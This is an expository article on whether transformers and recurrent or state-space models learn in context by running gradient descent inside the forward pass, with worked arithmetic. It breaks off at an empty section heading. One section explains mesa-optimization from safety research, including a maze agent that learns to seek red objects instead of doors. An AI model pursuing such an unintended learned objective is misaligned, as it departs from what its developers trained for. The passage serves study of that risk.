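# In-context learning as implicit optimization in attention and state-space models

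## In-context learning and the idea of an optimizer inside the forward pass

In-context learning occurs when a model improves at a task by using examples in its input, without any change to its trained weights. The models here are sequence models, which are neural networks that read a series of tokens (words, fragments of words, or lists of numbers) and predict what comes next. A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, which then normally stay fixed, so every forward pass (a run of the network from input to output) uses the same ones.

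A network can get better at a task partway through its input even though its weights, where it ordinarily stores what it learns, have not changed. One explanation is that the forward pass runs a learning algorithm. The network's activations, the intermediate numbers that it computes and then discards, would hold a small temporary model, and successive layers would fit that model to the examples in the input by something like gradient descent. If that is right, training has produced an optimizer that nobody wrote, which is why the question interests AI safety researchers as well as people who study how language models work.

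The term became common with OpenAI's language model GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) used it for the "inner loop" of learning within the forward pass, as opposed to the outer loop of training. They typically put 10 to 100 solved examples in the prompt, followed by a new case to complete. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of questions correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with more.

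*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the prompt "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", which the model completes with "dog". This may not count as learning, because a model trained on a lot of French already has the word pairs, and the two examples may only select which of its existing skills applies. Brown and colleagues left the question open and suspected that the answer varies by task. They wrote that the ability to translate must come from training. Invented words are a better candidate for learning from the prompt. After a definition of "Gigamuru" as a Japanese musical instrument, GPT-3 produced a sentence about an uncle who gave one as a gift, though its training text presumably never contained the word. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) still lists why in-context learning works among the questions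 worth exploring.

Garg and colleagues avoided the ambiguity by using numerical problems instead of language. Their main task was in-context linear regression. For each prompt, they drew a hidden vector $w$ of 20 random numbers and a series of random inputs $x_i$ of the same length. They computed each answer as $y_i = w^\top x_i$ (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products). The model received $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$ and so on, then a new $x$, and had to output the matching $y$. Every prompt had a fresh $w$, so the trained weights could not contain the answer. The standard statistical method for this problem, least squares, picks the $w$ with the smallest total squared error on the examples. A transformer with 9.5 million weights, trained from scratch on 64 such prompts at each of 500,000 steps, came close to the accuracy of least squares. On a scale where always answering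 zero scores about 1, the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Least squares reaches zero error after 20 examples, when there are as many equations as unknowns.

The model computes something from the examples in its prompt, even for tasks absent from its training, so it isn't just recalling memorized tasks. Its training included 32 million hidden vectors, and Garg and colleagues calculated that picking the best of these for each new prompt would still leave an error of about 0.2. When they retrained the model with only 10,000 distinct vectors, picking the best one would have left an error of about 0.5, but the model's error after 40 examples stayed about as low as before.

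This result is clean, but the network is rather artificial because it was trained only to learn from examples, whereas a language model is trained to predict the next token of ordinary text. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) make the same point about their own earlier work. They say that such training "forces" in-context learning, so its appearance is unsurprising, and they switched to next-token prediction for that reason.

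### Two ways of holding the past

To learn from earlier examples, a network has to carry them forward. A transformer does this like a student who keeps the whole transcript of a lecture and searches it again for each question. A recurrent model is like a student who keeps a single index card, revises it after every sentence, and answers from the card alone.

The transcript method is attention, around which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the transformer. An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three trained matrices to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The key works like a label, the value is the content filed under it, and the query is what the layer matches against the labels. For the output at position $t$, the layer takes the dot product of $q_t$ with every key so far, turns these scores into weights, and averages the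 values with those weights:

$$y_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad a_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t^\top k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t^\top k_j / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax takes the exponential of each scaled score and divides it by the total, so the weights are positive, sum to one, and favour the best match. For example, scaled scores of 2, 0 and 0 become weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Gu and Dao (2023) point out in *Mamba* that attention does not compress its context at all, which they see as the source of both its effectiveness and its inefficiency. The stored keys and values grow with every token, and so does the computation needed to produce the next one.

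Without the softmax, the same operation takes a different shape. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, replaced the exponential with a plain product of transformed queries and keys, which allows a rearrangement of the sum. Much of the theory of in-context learning uses the barest version of this linear attention, with no transformation and no division by a total:

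$$y_t = \sum_{i \le t} v_i\,(k_i^\top q_t) = \Big(\sum_{i \le t} v_i k_i^\top\Big) q_t = S_t\, q_t, \qquad S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$$

The left-hand sum requires the keys and values of all past tokens, while the right-hand form requires only the matrix $S_t$. At each token, the layer updates this matrix by adding $v_t k_t^\top$, which contains the product of every entry of the value with every entry of the key. With keys and values of length 64, $S_t$ holds 4,096 numbers regardless of context length. Softmax attention would store 1.28 million numbers for the keys and values of 10,000 tokens.

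That matrix is a recurrent state, a fixed-size memory that the model updates at each token. Linear attention therefore belongs to both families, and the main distinction is between softmax attention, whose memory grows with each token, and models with a fixed-size state. Softmax attention can in theory be rewritten exactly in the same form, but Katharopoulos and colleagues note that its transformed keys would be infinitely long.

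Other recurrent models hold their state as a list of numbers. Zucchet, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention*, use a simplified version of the modern designs, a gated linear recurrence:

$$h_{t+1} = \lambda \odot h_t + g^{\text{in}}(x_t), \qquad y_t = D\, g^{\text{out}}(h_t)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. At each step the model multiplies every entry of the state $h$ by its own factor in $\lambda$ and adds a term computed from the new input. A factor of 1 preserves an entry indefinitely, and a factor of 0 erases it. The matrix $D$ maps the gated state to the output. Each function $g$ is a gate that multiplies two linear functions of the same vector, $g(x) = (W_m x) \odot (W_x x)$. This gating matters because the state of linear attention consists of products of one function of the input with another, and a linear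 recurrence without gating can only add up rescaled inputs.

A state-space model is a recurrent model with a linear state update:

$$h_t = \bar{A}\, h_{t-1} + \bar{B}\, x_t, \qquad y_t = C\, h_t$$

Older state-space models use the same matrices at every step, so they treat every token the same way. Gu and Dao illustrate the drawback with a task in which the model must copy certain tokens scattered at random distances among irrelevant ones. A model with fixed matrices cannot pick out the relevant tokens. In Gu and Dao's model, Mamba, $B$, $C$ and a step size $\Delta$ depend on the current token, and $\Delta$ also changes $\bar{A}$ and $\bar{B}$, so the model can store one token and ignore the next. Zucchet and colleagues observe that Mamba also contains multiplicative gating, because it multiplies the input by a matrix computed from that input. In Gu and Dao's tests, a version of Mamba with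 about 3 billion weights matched transformers twice its size at language modeling.

### Gradient descent on a squared error

The algorithm that most of this research looks for inside the forward pass is about the simplest one that can solve the regression task. Take a linear model that predicts $Wx$ for an input $x$, and score it on $N$ examples with the squared-error loss. In the convention of von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, this is

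$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert W x_i - y_i \rVert^2$$

The gradient of $L$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest as $W$ changes. Gradient descent moves $W$ a short way in the opposite direction:

$$\Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (W x_i - y_i)\, x_i^\top$$

Each term of the sum is an error times the input that produced it, and the learning rate $\eta$ scales the step. Suppose the hidden rule is $y = 3x$, the examples are $(1, 3)$ and $(2, 6)$, the model has a single weight that starts at 0, and $\eta = 0.2$. The errors are $-3$ and $-6$. Multiplying them by their inputs gives $-3$ and $-12$, which average $-7.5$, so the weight increases by $0.2 \times 7.5 = 1.5$. The loss falls from 11.25 to about 2.81. A second step takes the weight to 2.25 and a third to 2.625, each halving the remaining distance to 3.

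These are batch gradient steps, since each one uses all the examples. An online gradient step uses only the current example, so their order can matter.

If $W$ starts at zero, the first batch step is $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i^\top$, a sum of products of the same form as the state $S_t$ of linear attention, with the targets $y_i$ as values and the inputs $x_i$ as keys. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that the two are exactly equivalent for a suitable choice of weights.

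### Base optimizers and mesa-optimizers

A network that runs such an algorithm involves two learning processes, one inside the other. The names for them come from AI safety. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". The elements might be outputs, plans or policies. The base optimizer is the outer training process, usually some form of gradient descent, which searches through possible algorithms by changing the network's weights. The standard by which it selects is the base objective. If training arrives at a model that is itself an optimizer, that model is a mesa-optimizer, and the standard by which it selects is the mesa-objective. ("Mesa"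 is meant as the opposite of "meta": one level below the base optimizer instead of one above.)

Programmers specify the base objective but not the mesa-objective, and training only ensures that the mesa-objective leads to good scores on the training data. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Reaching doors and reaching red things earn the same reward in training. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that had learned to reach red things would navigate competently to those objects instead of the doors.

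Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no search; the human who designed it did the optimizing. So a system that performs well on some objective is not necessarily an optimizer. They also expected the architecture to matter, though their argument did not involve attention. The examples they named as more likely to produce mesa-optimizers were recurrent networks and neural Turing machines, which are networks with an added memory.

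Researchers on in-context learning then took over the vocabulary. In the setup of von Oswald and colleagues' *Uncovering* paper, the base optimizer adjusts the trained weights to reduce next-token error. The hypothetical inner process adjusts a matrix $\Phi$ that exists only in the activations and that predicts each observation $s_{t'+1}$ from the one before it. Its mesa-objective at time $t$ is the squared error on the sequence so far:

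$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \rVert^2$$

If the transformer contains this loss, it is a by-product of training rather than something a designer specified. It is debatable whether fitting a matrix in this way counts as a "search" under the 2019 definition.

The idea of a network that learns to learn is much older than the transformer. In 1992 Schmidhuber proposed fast weights, which are temporary weights that one network sets for another as the input arrives. In 2001 Hochreiter and colleagues showed that gradient descent can train a recurrent network to run its own learning algorithm.

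### What "learns by gradient descent" can mean

The claim that transformers learn in context by gradient descent can mean three different things, which are easy to confuse.

The most modest claim is that a layer can represent the algorithm, meaning that for some setting of its weights, the layer's output equals the result of a gradient step. This can be proved without training a network, but the proof does not show that any actual network has those weights. A proof that an architecture cannot represent an algorithm would also show that the architecture cannot learn it.

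The claim that training finds such weights, or equivalent ones, is a separate one. Only experiments can show this, and each result applies only to the architecture, task and training data tested. Von Oswald and colleagues separate the two claims in their section headings, writing that linear attention "can" emulate gradient descent on linear regression and that trained transformers "do" mimic it. They also object that nobody has shown that training arrives at a parallel construction by Akyürek and colleagues.

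The third claim, and probably the one most readers take from the phrase, is that large pretrained language models use gradient descent when they pick up a task from a prompt. von Oswald and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and they expect their results on linear attention to explain only a limited part of a complex process. Language models differ considerably from the models in those experiments. They have softmax attention with nonlinear layers in between, and they are trained on human text rather than random vectors that follow a hidden linear rule. Any of these differences could lead training to a different solution. The same three claims arise for recurrent models, and an answer for one family may not hold for the other.

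Garg and colleagues found that a transformer's predictions were close to those of least squares. This does not show which procedure the transformer uses, because many procedures yield least-squares predictions. One can solve the equations directly, run gradient descent from zero for long enough, or revise a running solution after each example.

A theory that does not involve optimization also fits the same data. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) propose that a model infers which hidden concept the examples in a prompt share and predicts accordingly. On their synthetic text, both transformers and LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, learned in context. The regression task of Garg and colleagues has no noise and draws $w$ from a bell curve centred on zero. Under these conditions, the ideal Bayesian prediction equals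 the least-squares prediction for any number of examples, provided that least squares takes the smallest $w$ when several fit equally well. Matching least squares on that task therefore does not show whether a model is using Bayesian inference or optimization. The two accounts may also be compatible, because a gradient method is one way to compute the Bayesian answer.

Evidence about a network's mechanism has to come from inside the network. Researchers can compare its trained weights with a theoretical construction, try to read the supposed algorithm's intermediate results from its activations, or alter a component and check whether the output changes as it would if the network ran that algorithm. Zucchet and colleagues treat a close match in outputs as insufficient. After training a recurrent network to reproduce an attention layer, they examined its memory units and gates before concluding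 that it computed the same function. Claims about mesa-optimization require this kind of evidence because Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by the algorithm it runs, and two networks with identical predictions can run different algorithms.

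## What attention and recurrent layers can compute

To look for gradient descent inside a trained network, researchers need to know what it would look like. Several groups have worked this out by choosing weights for a layer by hand and proving that its output equals the result of a gradient step. One small regression problem is enough to check these constructions with arithmetic and compare them.

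The task is to predict $y$ at $x = 3$ from two examples, $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 5)$. The temporary model is $y = wx$, with the weight $w$ starting at 0 and a learning rate of 0.2. The errors on the two examples are $-2$ and $-5$. Multiplying them by their inputs gives $-2$ and $-10$, which average $-6$, so one batch gradient step raises $w$ to $0.2 \times 6 = 1.2$. The prediction for $x = 3$ is now 3.6. The least-squares weight is $w = (1 \cdot 2 + 2 \cdot 5)/(1^2 + 2^2) = 2.4$, which gives a prediction of 7.2. Some error remains even with that weight, because no line through the origin passes through both points.

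### One attention layer, one gradient step

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald and colleagues take a gradient step without storing the temporary model at all. If a gradient step changes the weight matrix $W$ by $\Delta W$, the error on example $i$ becomes

$$(W + \Delta W)x_i - y_i = W x_i - (y_i - \Delta W x_i)$$

The error is the same whether the step updates the weights, as on the left side, or the targets, as on the right. Transformer layers already update tokens, so a network can take the step by changing the targets in its tokens.

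Suppose each context token is a vector $e_i = (x_i, y_i)$ that holds an input and its target together. A linear attention layer adds a sum over the context to each token $j$:

$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P \sum_{i=1}^{N} (W_V e_i)(W_K e_i)^\top (W_Q e_j)$$

The matrices $W_V$, $W_K$ and $W_Q$ produce the values, keys and queries, and $P$ is an output projection. Von Oswald and colleagues choose

$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I_x & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ W_0 & -I_y \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \frac{\eta}{N} I$$

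where $I$, $I_x$ and $I_y$ are identity matrices, which leave a vector unchanged, and $W_0$ holds the starting weights of the temporary model. The key and query matrices keep the $x$ part of a token and blank out the rest. The value matrix returns $W_0 x_i - y_i$, which is the error on example $i$ before any learning. The layer therefore leaves $x_j$ alone and adds this to $y_j$:

$$\frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (W_0 x_i - y_i)\, x_i^\top x_j = -\Delta W x_j$$

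So $y_j$ becomes $y_j - \Delta W x_j$, which is the edited target. This is the paper's Proposition 1. The test token has no target, so its $y$ slot starts at $-W_0 x_{\text{test}}$. The layer changes this to $-(W_0 + \Delta W)x_{\text{test}}$, and a final projection flips the sign to give the prediction.

In the example, $W_0$ is 0, so the values are $-2$ and $-5$. The keys are 1 and 2 and the query is 3, so the key-query products are 3 and 6, and the attention sum is $(-2)(3) + (-5)(6) = -36$. The projection multiplies this sum by $0.2/2 = 0.1$, which moves the slot from 0 to $-3.6$. Flipping the sign gives 3.6, the same prediction as before. The two calculations differ only in the order of multiplication. Gradient descent combines the errors and inputs into a weight and then applies it to the query, whereas attention multiplies each input by the query first and never computes the weight.

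The learning rate and $W_0$ are set by the trained matrices, so they are the same for every prompt. This is a restriction because the best rate depends on the data. In the example, a rate of 0.4 would reach the least-squares answer in one step, and any rate above 0.8 would make the weight swing further from that answer with every step. Training can at best find a rate that does well on average over the training tasks. The matrices are not unique, because only the products $PW_V$ and $W_K^\top W_Q$ affect the output, and doubling one product while halving the other leaves the output unchanged. Any comparison of a trained layer with this construction has to allow for that.

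Unlike a standard transformer, the construction has no softmax. A softmax would turn the scores 3 and 6 into weights of about 0.05 and 0.95, and the weighted average of the targets 2 and 5 would be about 4.86. This average always lies between 2 and 5, however large the query, while a linear prediction has to keep growing with $x$. The construction also leaves the test token out of the keys and values, but this makes no difference when $W_0 = 0$ because the test token's value is then zero.

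A single gradient descent step from zero only sums products of targets and inputs, so "gradient descent" is arguably a generous name for it. Zucchet and colleagues liken the corresponding state update to Hebbian learning, a rule from neuroscience in which a connection strengthens when the units at both ends are active together. The gradient description is more informative once there is a second step, because that step depends on the errors left by the first.

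### Stacked layers, learned features and separate tokens

The layer updates the context tokens as well as the test token. In the example, the first target falls from 2 to 0.8 and the second from 5 to 2.6. These values are the original targets minus the predictions at $w = 1.2$. A second layer with the same matrices computes $-(0.8 \cdot 1 + 2.6 \cdot 2) \cdot 3 \cdot 0.1 = -1.8$ for the test token, whose slot moves to $-5.4$. The prediction is 5.4, which matches a second gradient step from $w = 1.2$ to $w = 1.8$. A third layer gives 6.3 and a fourth 6.75, each halving the distance to 7.2. A stack of $K$ such layers performs $K$ steps, so the network's depth limits the number of steps.

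The stack reproduces batch gradient descent only if every context token can attend to all the others, but tokens in a language model attend only to themselves and earlier tokens. The first example's token could then use only its own target, which would fall to 1.8 instead of 0.8, and two layers would predict 5.7 instead of 5.4. The first step is unaffected because the test token comes last and can attend to every example. The later steps still use errors to improve the prediction, but they no longer equal batch steps.

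With other weights, a linear attention layer can also change the $x$ part of each token. Von Oswald and colleagues note that the layer can multiply the inputs by a matrix it computes from them, which changes how fast later steps converge.

A method that fits only linear functions would explain little of what language models do. Von Oswald and colleagues' Proposition 2 therefore brings in another standard part of the transformer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token separately. If an MLP turns $x_i$ into a vector of features $m(x_i)$ before the attention layer, the layer takes a gradient step on

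$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert W m(x_i) - y_i \rVert^2$$

The two points in the example lie exactly on the curve $y = x^2 + 1$. Given the features $m(x) = (1, x^2)$, a linear fit can find that curve and predict 10 for $x = 3$. The two points don't determine whether 10 or 7.2 is the better prediction. Which one the network predicts depends on the MLP's features, and the MLP's weights are fixed after training. The prompt only determines how the network combines the features. This may not limit the network much. Von Oswald and colleagues cite earlier work on networks trained to adapt quickly, in which changing only the output layer often did nearly as well as changing every layer.

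Proposition 1 also assumes that each token already holds both $x$ and $y$. In most experiments, and in ordinary text, inputs and targets arrive as separate tokens. Proposition 3 gives weights for an attention layer that joins them. Each token carries a position code, a vector with a single 1 marking its place in the sequence. The keys are these codes, and the queries are the codes shifted by one place, so each token matches only the next one. The layer then overwrites the position code with the contents of the matching token, which turns the token for $x_1$ into $(x_1, y_1)$. The layer can be linear or use a softmax. In a model whose tokens cannot attend to later ones, the token for $y_1$ must instead copy the $x_1$ before it.

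The copying also creates some unwanted pairs. In the example, the token for the first target would pick up the second input and form the pair $(2, 2)$, which the next layer would treat as another example. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest a second attention head that sets the tokens holding these pairs to zero. They add that in language these pairs would be worth keeping, since any two tokens could be an input and its target. In this scheme, in-context regression on separate tokens therefore takes at least two attention layers, one to copy and one to take the gradient step.

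### Gradient descent as a program of small operations

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, reached a similar result with a different construction. They kept the softmax, the MLPs and layer normalization (a step that rescales each token's vector), and they represented $x$ and $y$ as separate tokens. They showed that one transformer layer can perform any of four basic operations: copying numbers from one token to another, multiplying matrices within a token, dividing, and forming linear combinations. They then wrote a gradient step as a program in these operations. The program copies $x$ into the token that holds $y$, computes $w^\top x$, subtracts $y$, multiplies the error by $x$, and uses the result to update $w$. It then copies the new $w$ to the test token and multiplies it by the test input.

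Here attention only moves numbers around. Position codes with very large entries push almost all of the softmax weight onto one token, so the "average" is a copy of that token. The multiplication happens in the MLP, which has no built-in way to multiply two of its inputs. Akyürek and colleagues obtain products from the curvature of the GeLU, a smooth function that many MLPs apply to each number:

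$$xy \approx \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\,\big(\mathrm{GeLU}(x+y) - \mathrm{GeLU}(x) - \mathrm{GeLU}(y)\big)$$

For $x = 0.1$ and $y = 0.2$, the right-hand side is about 0.0195, while the true product is 0.02. The approximation is more accurate for smaller numbers, so the network can scale its inputs down first and scale the result back up. Von Oswald and colleagues don't need this approximation, because a linear attention layer already multiplies values, keys and queries together.

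Akyürek and colleagues' first theorem covers a gradient step on a single example, with an optional penalty on large weights. The step needs a fixed number of layers and a hidden size (the length of each token's vector) proportional to $d$, the length of $x$. Processing $n$ examples one at a time therefore takes a number of layers proportional to $n$, while a single linear attention layer processes the whole batch.

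The steps are also online, so the order of the examples affects the prediction. With a step size of 0.2 and no averaging, the first example, $(1, 2)$, moves $w$ from 0 to 0.4. The error on the second, $(2, 5)$, is then $0.8 - 5 = -4.2$, which moves $w$ to 2.08 and gives a prediction of 6.24. In the reverse order, $(2, 5)$ moves $w$ from 0 to 2. That weight fits $(1, 2)$ exactly, so $w$ stays at 2 and the prediction is 6.

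Their second theorem concerns ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty $\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$ that keeps the weights small. The exact solution is $(X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y$, where the rows of $X$ are the inputs. Inverting a matrix is hard for a transformer to do in one go, but the Sherman–Morrison formula updates an existing inverse when one more example arrives:

$$(A + x x^\top)^{-1} = A^{-1} - \frac{A^{-1} x x^\top A^{-1}}{1 + x^\top A^{-1} x}$$

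In the example with $\lambda = 1$, the inverse starts at 1, drops to $1/2$ after the first example and to $1/6$ after the second. Multiplying $1/6$ by the sum of targets times inputs, which is 12, gives $w = 2$ and a prediction of 6. Each update again needs a fixed number of layers, but the hidden size grows with $d^2$ because a token has to hold a matrix.

The same architecture can therefore represent both gradient descent and an exact method that uses no gradients, so a construction alone cannot show which one a trained network uses. Akyürek and colleagues make the narrower claim that transformers can implement learning algorithms with modest computational resources. Earlier theorems showed that transformers can approximate almost any function, but generally required very high precision, very deep networks or an external memory.

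### The same sum in a recurrent state

Linear attention can store its sum of value-key products in a fixed-size matrix. A recurrent layer whose state is a vector can maintain the same sum, though this is less obvious. Zucchet and colleagues proved that the gated linear recurrence described earlier can reproduce any linear attention layer exactly with a finite number of units.

In this construction, one of the input gate's two linear functions outputs the entries of the value and the other outputs the entries of the key, repeated so that every value entry is multiplied by every key entry. For vectors of length $d$, this gives $d^2$ products. Each product goes to a memory unit with a factor of 1, which keeps a running total. Another $d$ units, with a factor of 0, hold only the current query. The output gate multiplies each total by the matching entry of the query, and the readout matrix $D$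 adds up the results.

For the regression example, one memory unit and one query unit are enough:

| Token $(x, y)$ | Product $yx$ | Memory unit | Query unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 2)$ | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| $(2, 5)$ | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| $(3, 0)$ | 0 | 12 | 3 |

The test token has 0 in place of a target, so it adds nothing to the memory. The output gate computes $12 \times 3 = 36$, and a readout weight of 0.1 turns this into 3.6. Unlike the attention calculation, this one stores the temporary model, because the memory unit holds 12, which is the learned weight 1.2 before scaling by 0.1.

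In general, the construction takes $d^2 + d$ units, or 4,160 for $d = 64$. Zucchet and colleagues found two ways to shrink it. One applies when the value matrix is invertible. Linear attention depends on the key and query matrices only through $W_K^\top W_Q$, so the keys can be set equal to the values and the queries adjusted to compensate. The matrix of key-value products is then symmetric, so the layer needs to store only the diagonal and the entries on one side of it. This reduces the total to $d(d+1)/2 + d$ units, or 2,144 for $d = 64$.

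The value matrix for gradient descent from $W_0 = 0$ discards $x$, so it is not invertible, but the second saving still applies. When the matrices have low rank, meaning that they respond to only a few independent directions, the layer needs at most $\text{rank}(W_K^\top W_Q)\,(\text{rank}(W_V) + 1)$ units. The example has tokens of length 2, so the full construction would use six units. Both ranks are 1, which reduces this to the two units in the table.

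The number of parameters is a bigger problem. The output gate has about $d^2$ inputs and $d^2$ outputs, so its matrices contain on the order of $d^4$ entries. For $d = 64$, that is about 34 million entries, nearly all of them zero, while the linear attention layer has only $3d^2 = 12{,}288$. Attention's design fixes which products are multiplied by which query entries, whereas a general-purpose gate must encode this pattern in its weights. Zucchet and colleagues describe their result as partly negative for this reason.

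A different gate, called a "side gate", reduces the requirement to order $d^3$. It multiplies the state directly by a linear function of the current token, which makes the query units unnecessary.

A gated recurrence can let its memory fade at any rate, but plain linear attention can only keep a past token at full strength or use the current one. Plain linear attention therefore cannot reproduce every gated recurrence. Zucchet and colleagues show that adding a decay to the accumulated products removes this limitation.

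### Why an LSTM can do this and a GRU cannot

The recurrent layers that people actually use have gates in different places, and some of them lack what the construction needs. Zucchet and colleagues worked out how many layers of each type would reproduce one layer of linear attention:

| Layer | Layers needed | Where the multiplications happen |
|---|---|---|
| LRU (a linear recurrence with an output gate) | 2 | The first layer's output gate acts as the second layer's input gate |
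| LRU with an added input gate | 1 | Input and output gates |
| Mamba | 1 | Input-dependent matrices and a side gate |
| LSTM | 1 | Input and output gates |
| GRU | No number suffices | No clean way to multiply keys by values |

The entry for Mamba is based on a simplified version of the model. Zucchet and colleagues leave out Mamba's short convolution, its separate recurrence for each coordinate, and the particular form of its parameters. Mamba's input-dependent matrix $B$ supplies the products of keys and values, and its side gate can apply the query.

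The GRU is a relative of the LSTM, and the difference between them comes down to how they write to memory. An LSTM updates its memory $c$ and its output $h$ by

$$c_{t+1} = f \odot c_t + g \odot \tilde{c}, \qquad h_{t+1} = o \odot \tanh(c_{t+1})$$

The gates $f$, $g$ and $o$ and the candidate $\tilde{c}$ all depend on the current input and the previous output. To imitate attention, an LSTM keeps $f$ at 1 so that nothing in memory fades, and uses $g$ for the values, $\tilde{c}$ for the keys and $o$ for the query. The product $g \odot \tilde{c}$ then accumulates in memory as in the table of the worked example. The functions that keep the gates and the output within bounds distort these products. An LSTM can limit the distortion by working with very small numbers, where these functions are nearly linear, and by using extra units to subtract the constant that the gates add. Zucchet and colleagues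 suspect that training is less likely to find such a specific arrangement in an LSTM than in newer linear recurrences.

A GRU updates its state with a single gate $z$:

$$h_{t+1} = (1 - z) \odot h_t + z \odot \tilde{h}$$

The layer keeps its old state intact only when the gate $z$ is 0, and then it cannot add new information. To add the product of a key and a value, $z$ has to carry one of them, so the factor $1 - z$ erases part of the memory. For example, if the state is 2 after the first example and the layer should add $5 \times 2 = 10$, the new state should be 12. If $z$ carries the 5 as 0.5 and the candidate carries the 2 as 20 (ignoring the tanh, which would cap it at 1), the new state is instead $0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 20 = 11$. The amount erased also varies with the data, since it depends on the target that $z$ carries. More layers do not help, because none of them can form the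 exact product that the next one would need.

The contrast is less sharp than "can" and "cannot" suggest. With $z$ at 0.05 and a candidate of 200, the state would be 11.9, so a smaller gate loses less of the old state, but it always loses some. Zucchet and colleagues mention a related exception in a footnote. Without the tanh, a GRU could make each candidate so large that the old state hardly matters, and correct for the resulting growth in the next layer. The LSTM construction is also an approximation. Their argument rules out an exact copy of linear attention in a GRU, but not in-context learning by some other method.

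### A recurrent layer built for regression

In *Learning in the Recurrent State*, Tian, Sushma and colleagues (2024) took the opposite approach and designed a layer, GRIL (Gradient-based Recurrent In-context Learner), around the gradient step. They first circulated the paper as *State-space models can learn in-context by gradient descent*.

GRIL reads a sequence $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \dots$ through a window of three tokens that moves two places at a time, so each step has $x_t$, $y_t$ and the next input $x_{t+1}$ in view. The state is a matrix $Z$, and the layer computes

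$$Z_t = Z_{t-1} + y_t x_t^\top, \qquad o_t = \frac{\eta}{t}\, Z_t\, x_{t+1}$$

In the example, the first window contains 1, 2 and 2. The state becomes 2, and the layer predicts $0.2 \times 2 \times 2 = 0.8$ for the second input. The second window contains 2, 5 and 3, the state becomes 12, and the prediction is $0.1 \times 12 \times 3 = 3.6$. A small matrix of trained weights determines which tokens in the window the layer multiplies together, and another set of weights determines which token is the query. With a window of one token, GRIL is ordinary linear attention. The wider window replaces von Oswald and colleagues' copying layer, so one layer can join $x$ to $y$ and take the gradient step.

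For inputs and targets of length $f$, the construction has on the order of $f^2$ parameters, compared with $f^4$ for the gated recurrence of Zucchet and colleagues. It needs fewer because the multiplication of values and keys is built into the layer. Linear attention already had this built-in multiplication and used a similar number of parameters.

GRIL's treatment of further steps is more novel. A second accumulator stores $\tilde{Z}_t = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$, which is 5 in the example. Each further gradient step then needs only the two sums:

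$$W_l = W_{l-1} - \frac{\eta}{t}\,\big(\tilde{Z}_t W_{l-1} - Z_t^\top\big)$$

With sums of 12 and 5, this becomes $w \leftarrow w + 0.1\,(12 - 5w)$, which takes the weight from 0 to 1.2, 1.8 and then 2.1. The network can discard the examples and still take any number of steps. These are true batch steps even though the model reads from left to right, because both sums are complete by the time the query arrives. Tian and colleagues point out that a single layer could run in a loop, with each extra step taking about $f^2$ operations regardless of context length, but they did not test this.

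Batch steps were chosen because the order of the examples in a prompt should not matter and because a gradient from one example is noisy. Layers built on the delta rule instead correct their state after every token.

The match is exact only for linear models. If the temporary model passes its output through a nonlinear function such as a sigmoid, even the first gradient generally depends on $\sum_i x_i$, which GRIL does not store. An added MLP can only estimate the missing information.

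When Tian and colleagues trained a one-layer GRIL from random weights on linear regression, its error was 0.206, against 0.207 for one exact gradient step with a tuned rate, and its weights aligned with the construction. One step of Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the loss, scored 0.114, so the layer had not learned a stronger method. Its design follows the gradient step so closely that it could learn little else. With two layers, the error was 0.141, better than the 0.156 of two plain gradient steps, so the trained stack was no longer doing plain gradient descent. The layer also works on ordinary text, though not especially well. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error; lower is better) was 16.77, against 15.77 for Mamba-2, a successor to Mamba of about the same size.

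The window size strongly affected GRIL's error. With one or two tokens, GRIL cannot see $x_t$, $y_t$ and $x_{t+1}$ together, and its error was 0.835 with one token and 0.668 with two. Windows of four and five tokens contain everything that a window of three does, and the layer could give the extra tokens a weight of zero, so weights that perform the gradient step exist for those windows too. But training did not produce them, and the error was 0.836 in both cases. Tian and colleagues attribute this to optimization rather than a lack of capacity. Zucchet and colleagues found the same gap with the LSTM, which never learned the weights that would have reproduced attention. Akyürek and colleagues had allowed for this gap by stating their theorems as bounds on the network size needed to "implement (though not necessarily learn)" each algorithm.

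## What small trained transformers learn

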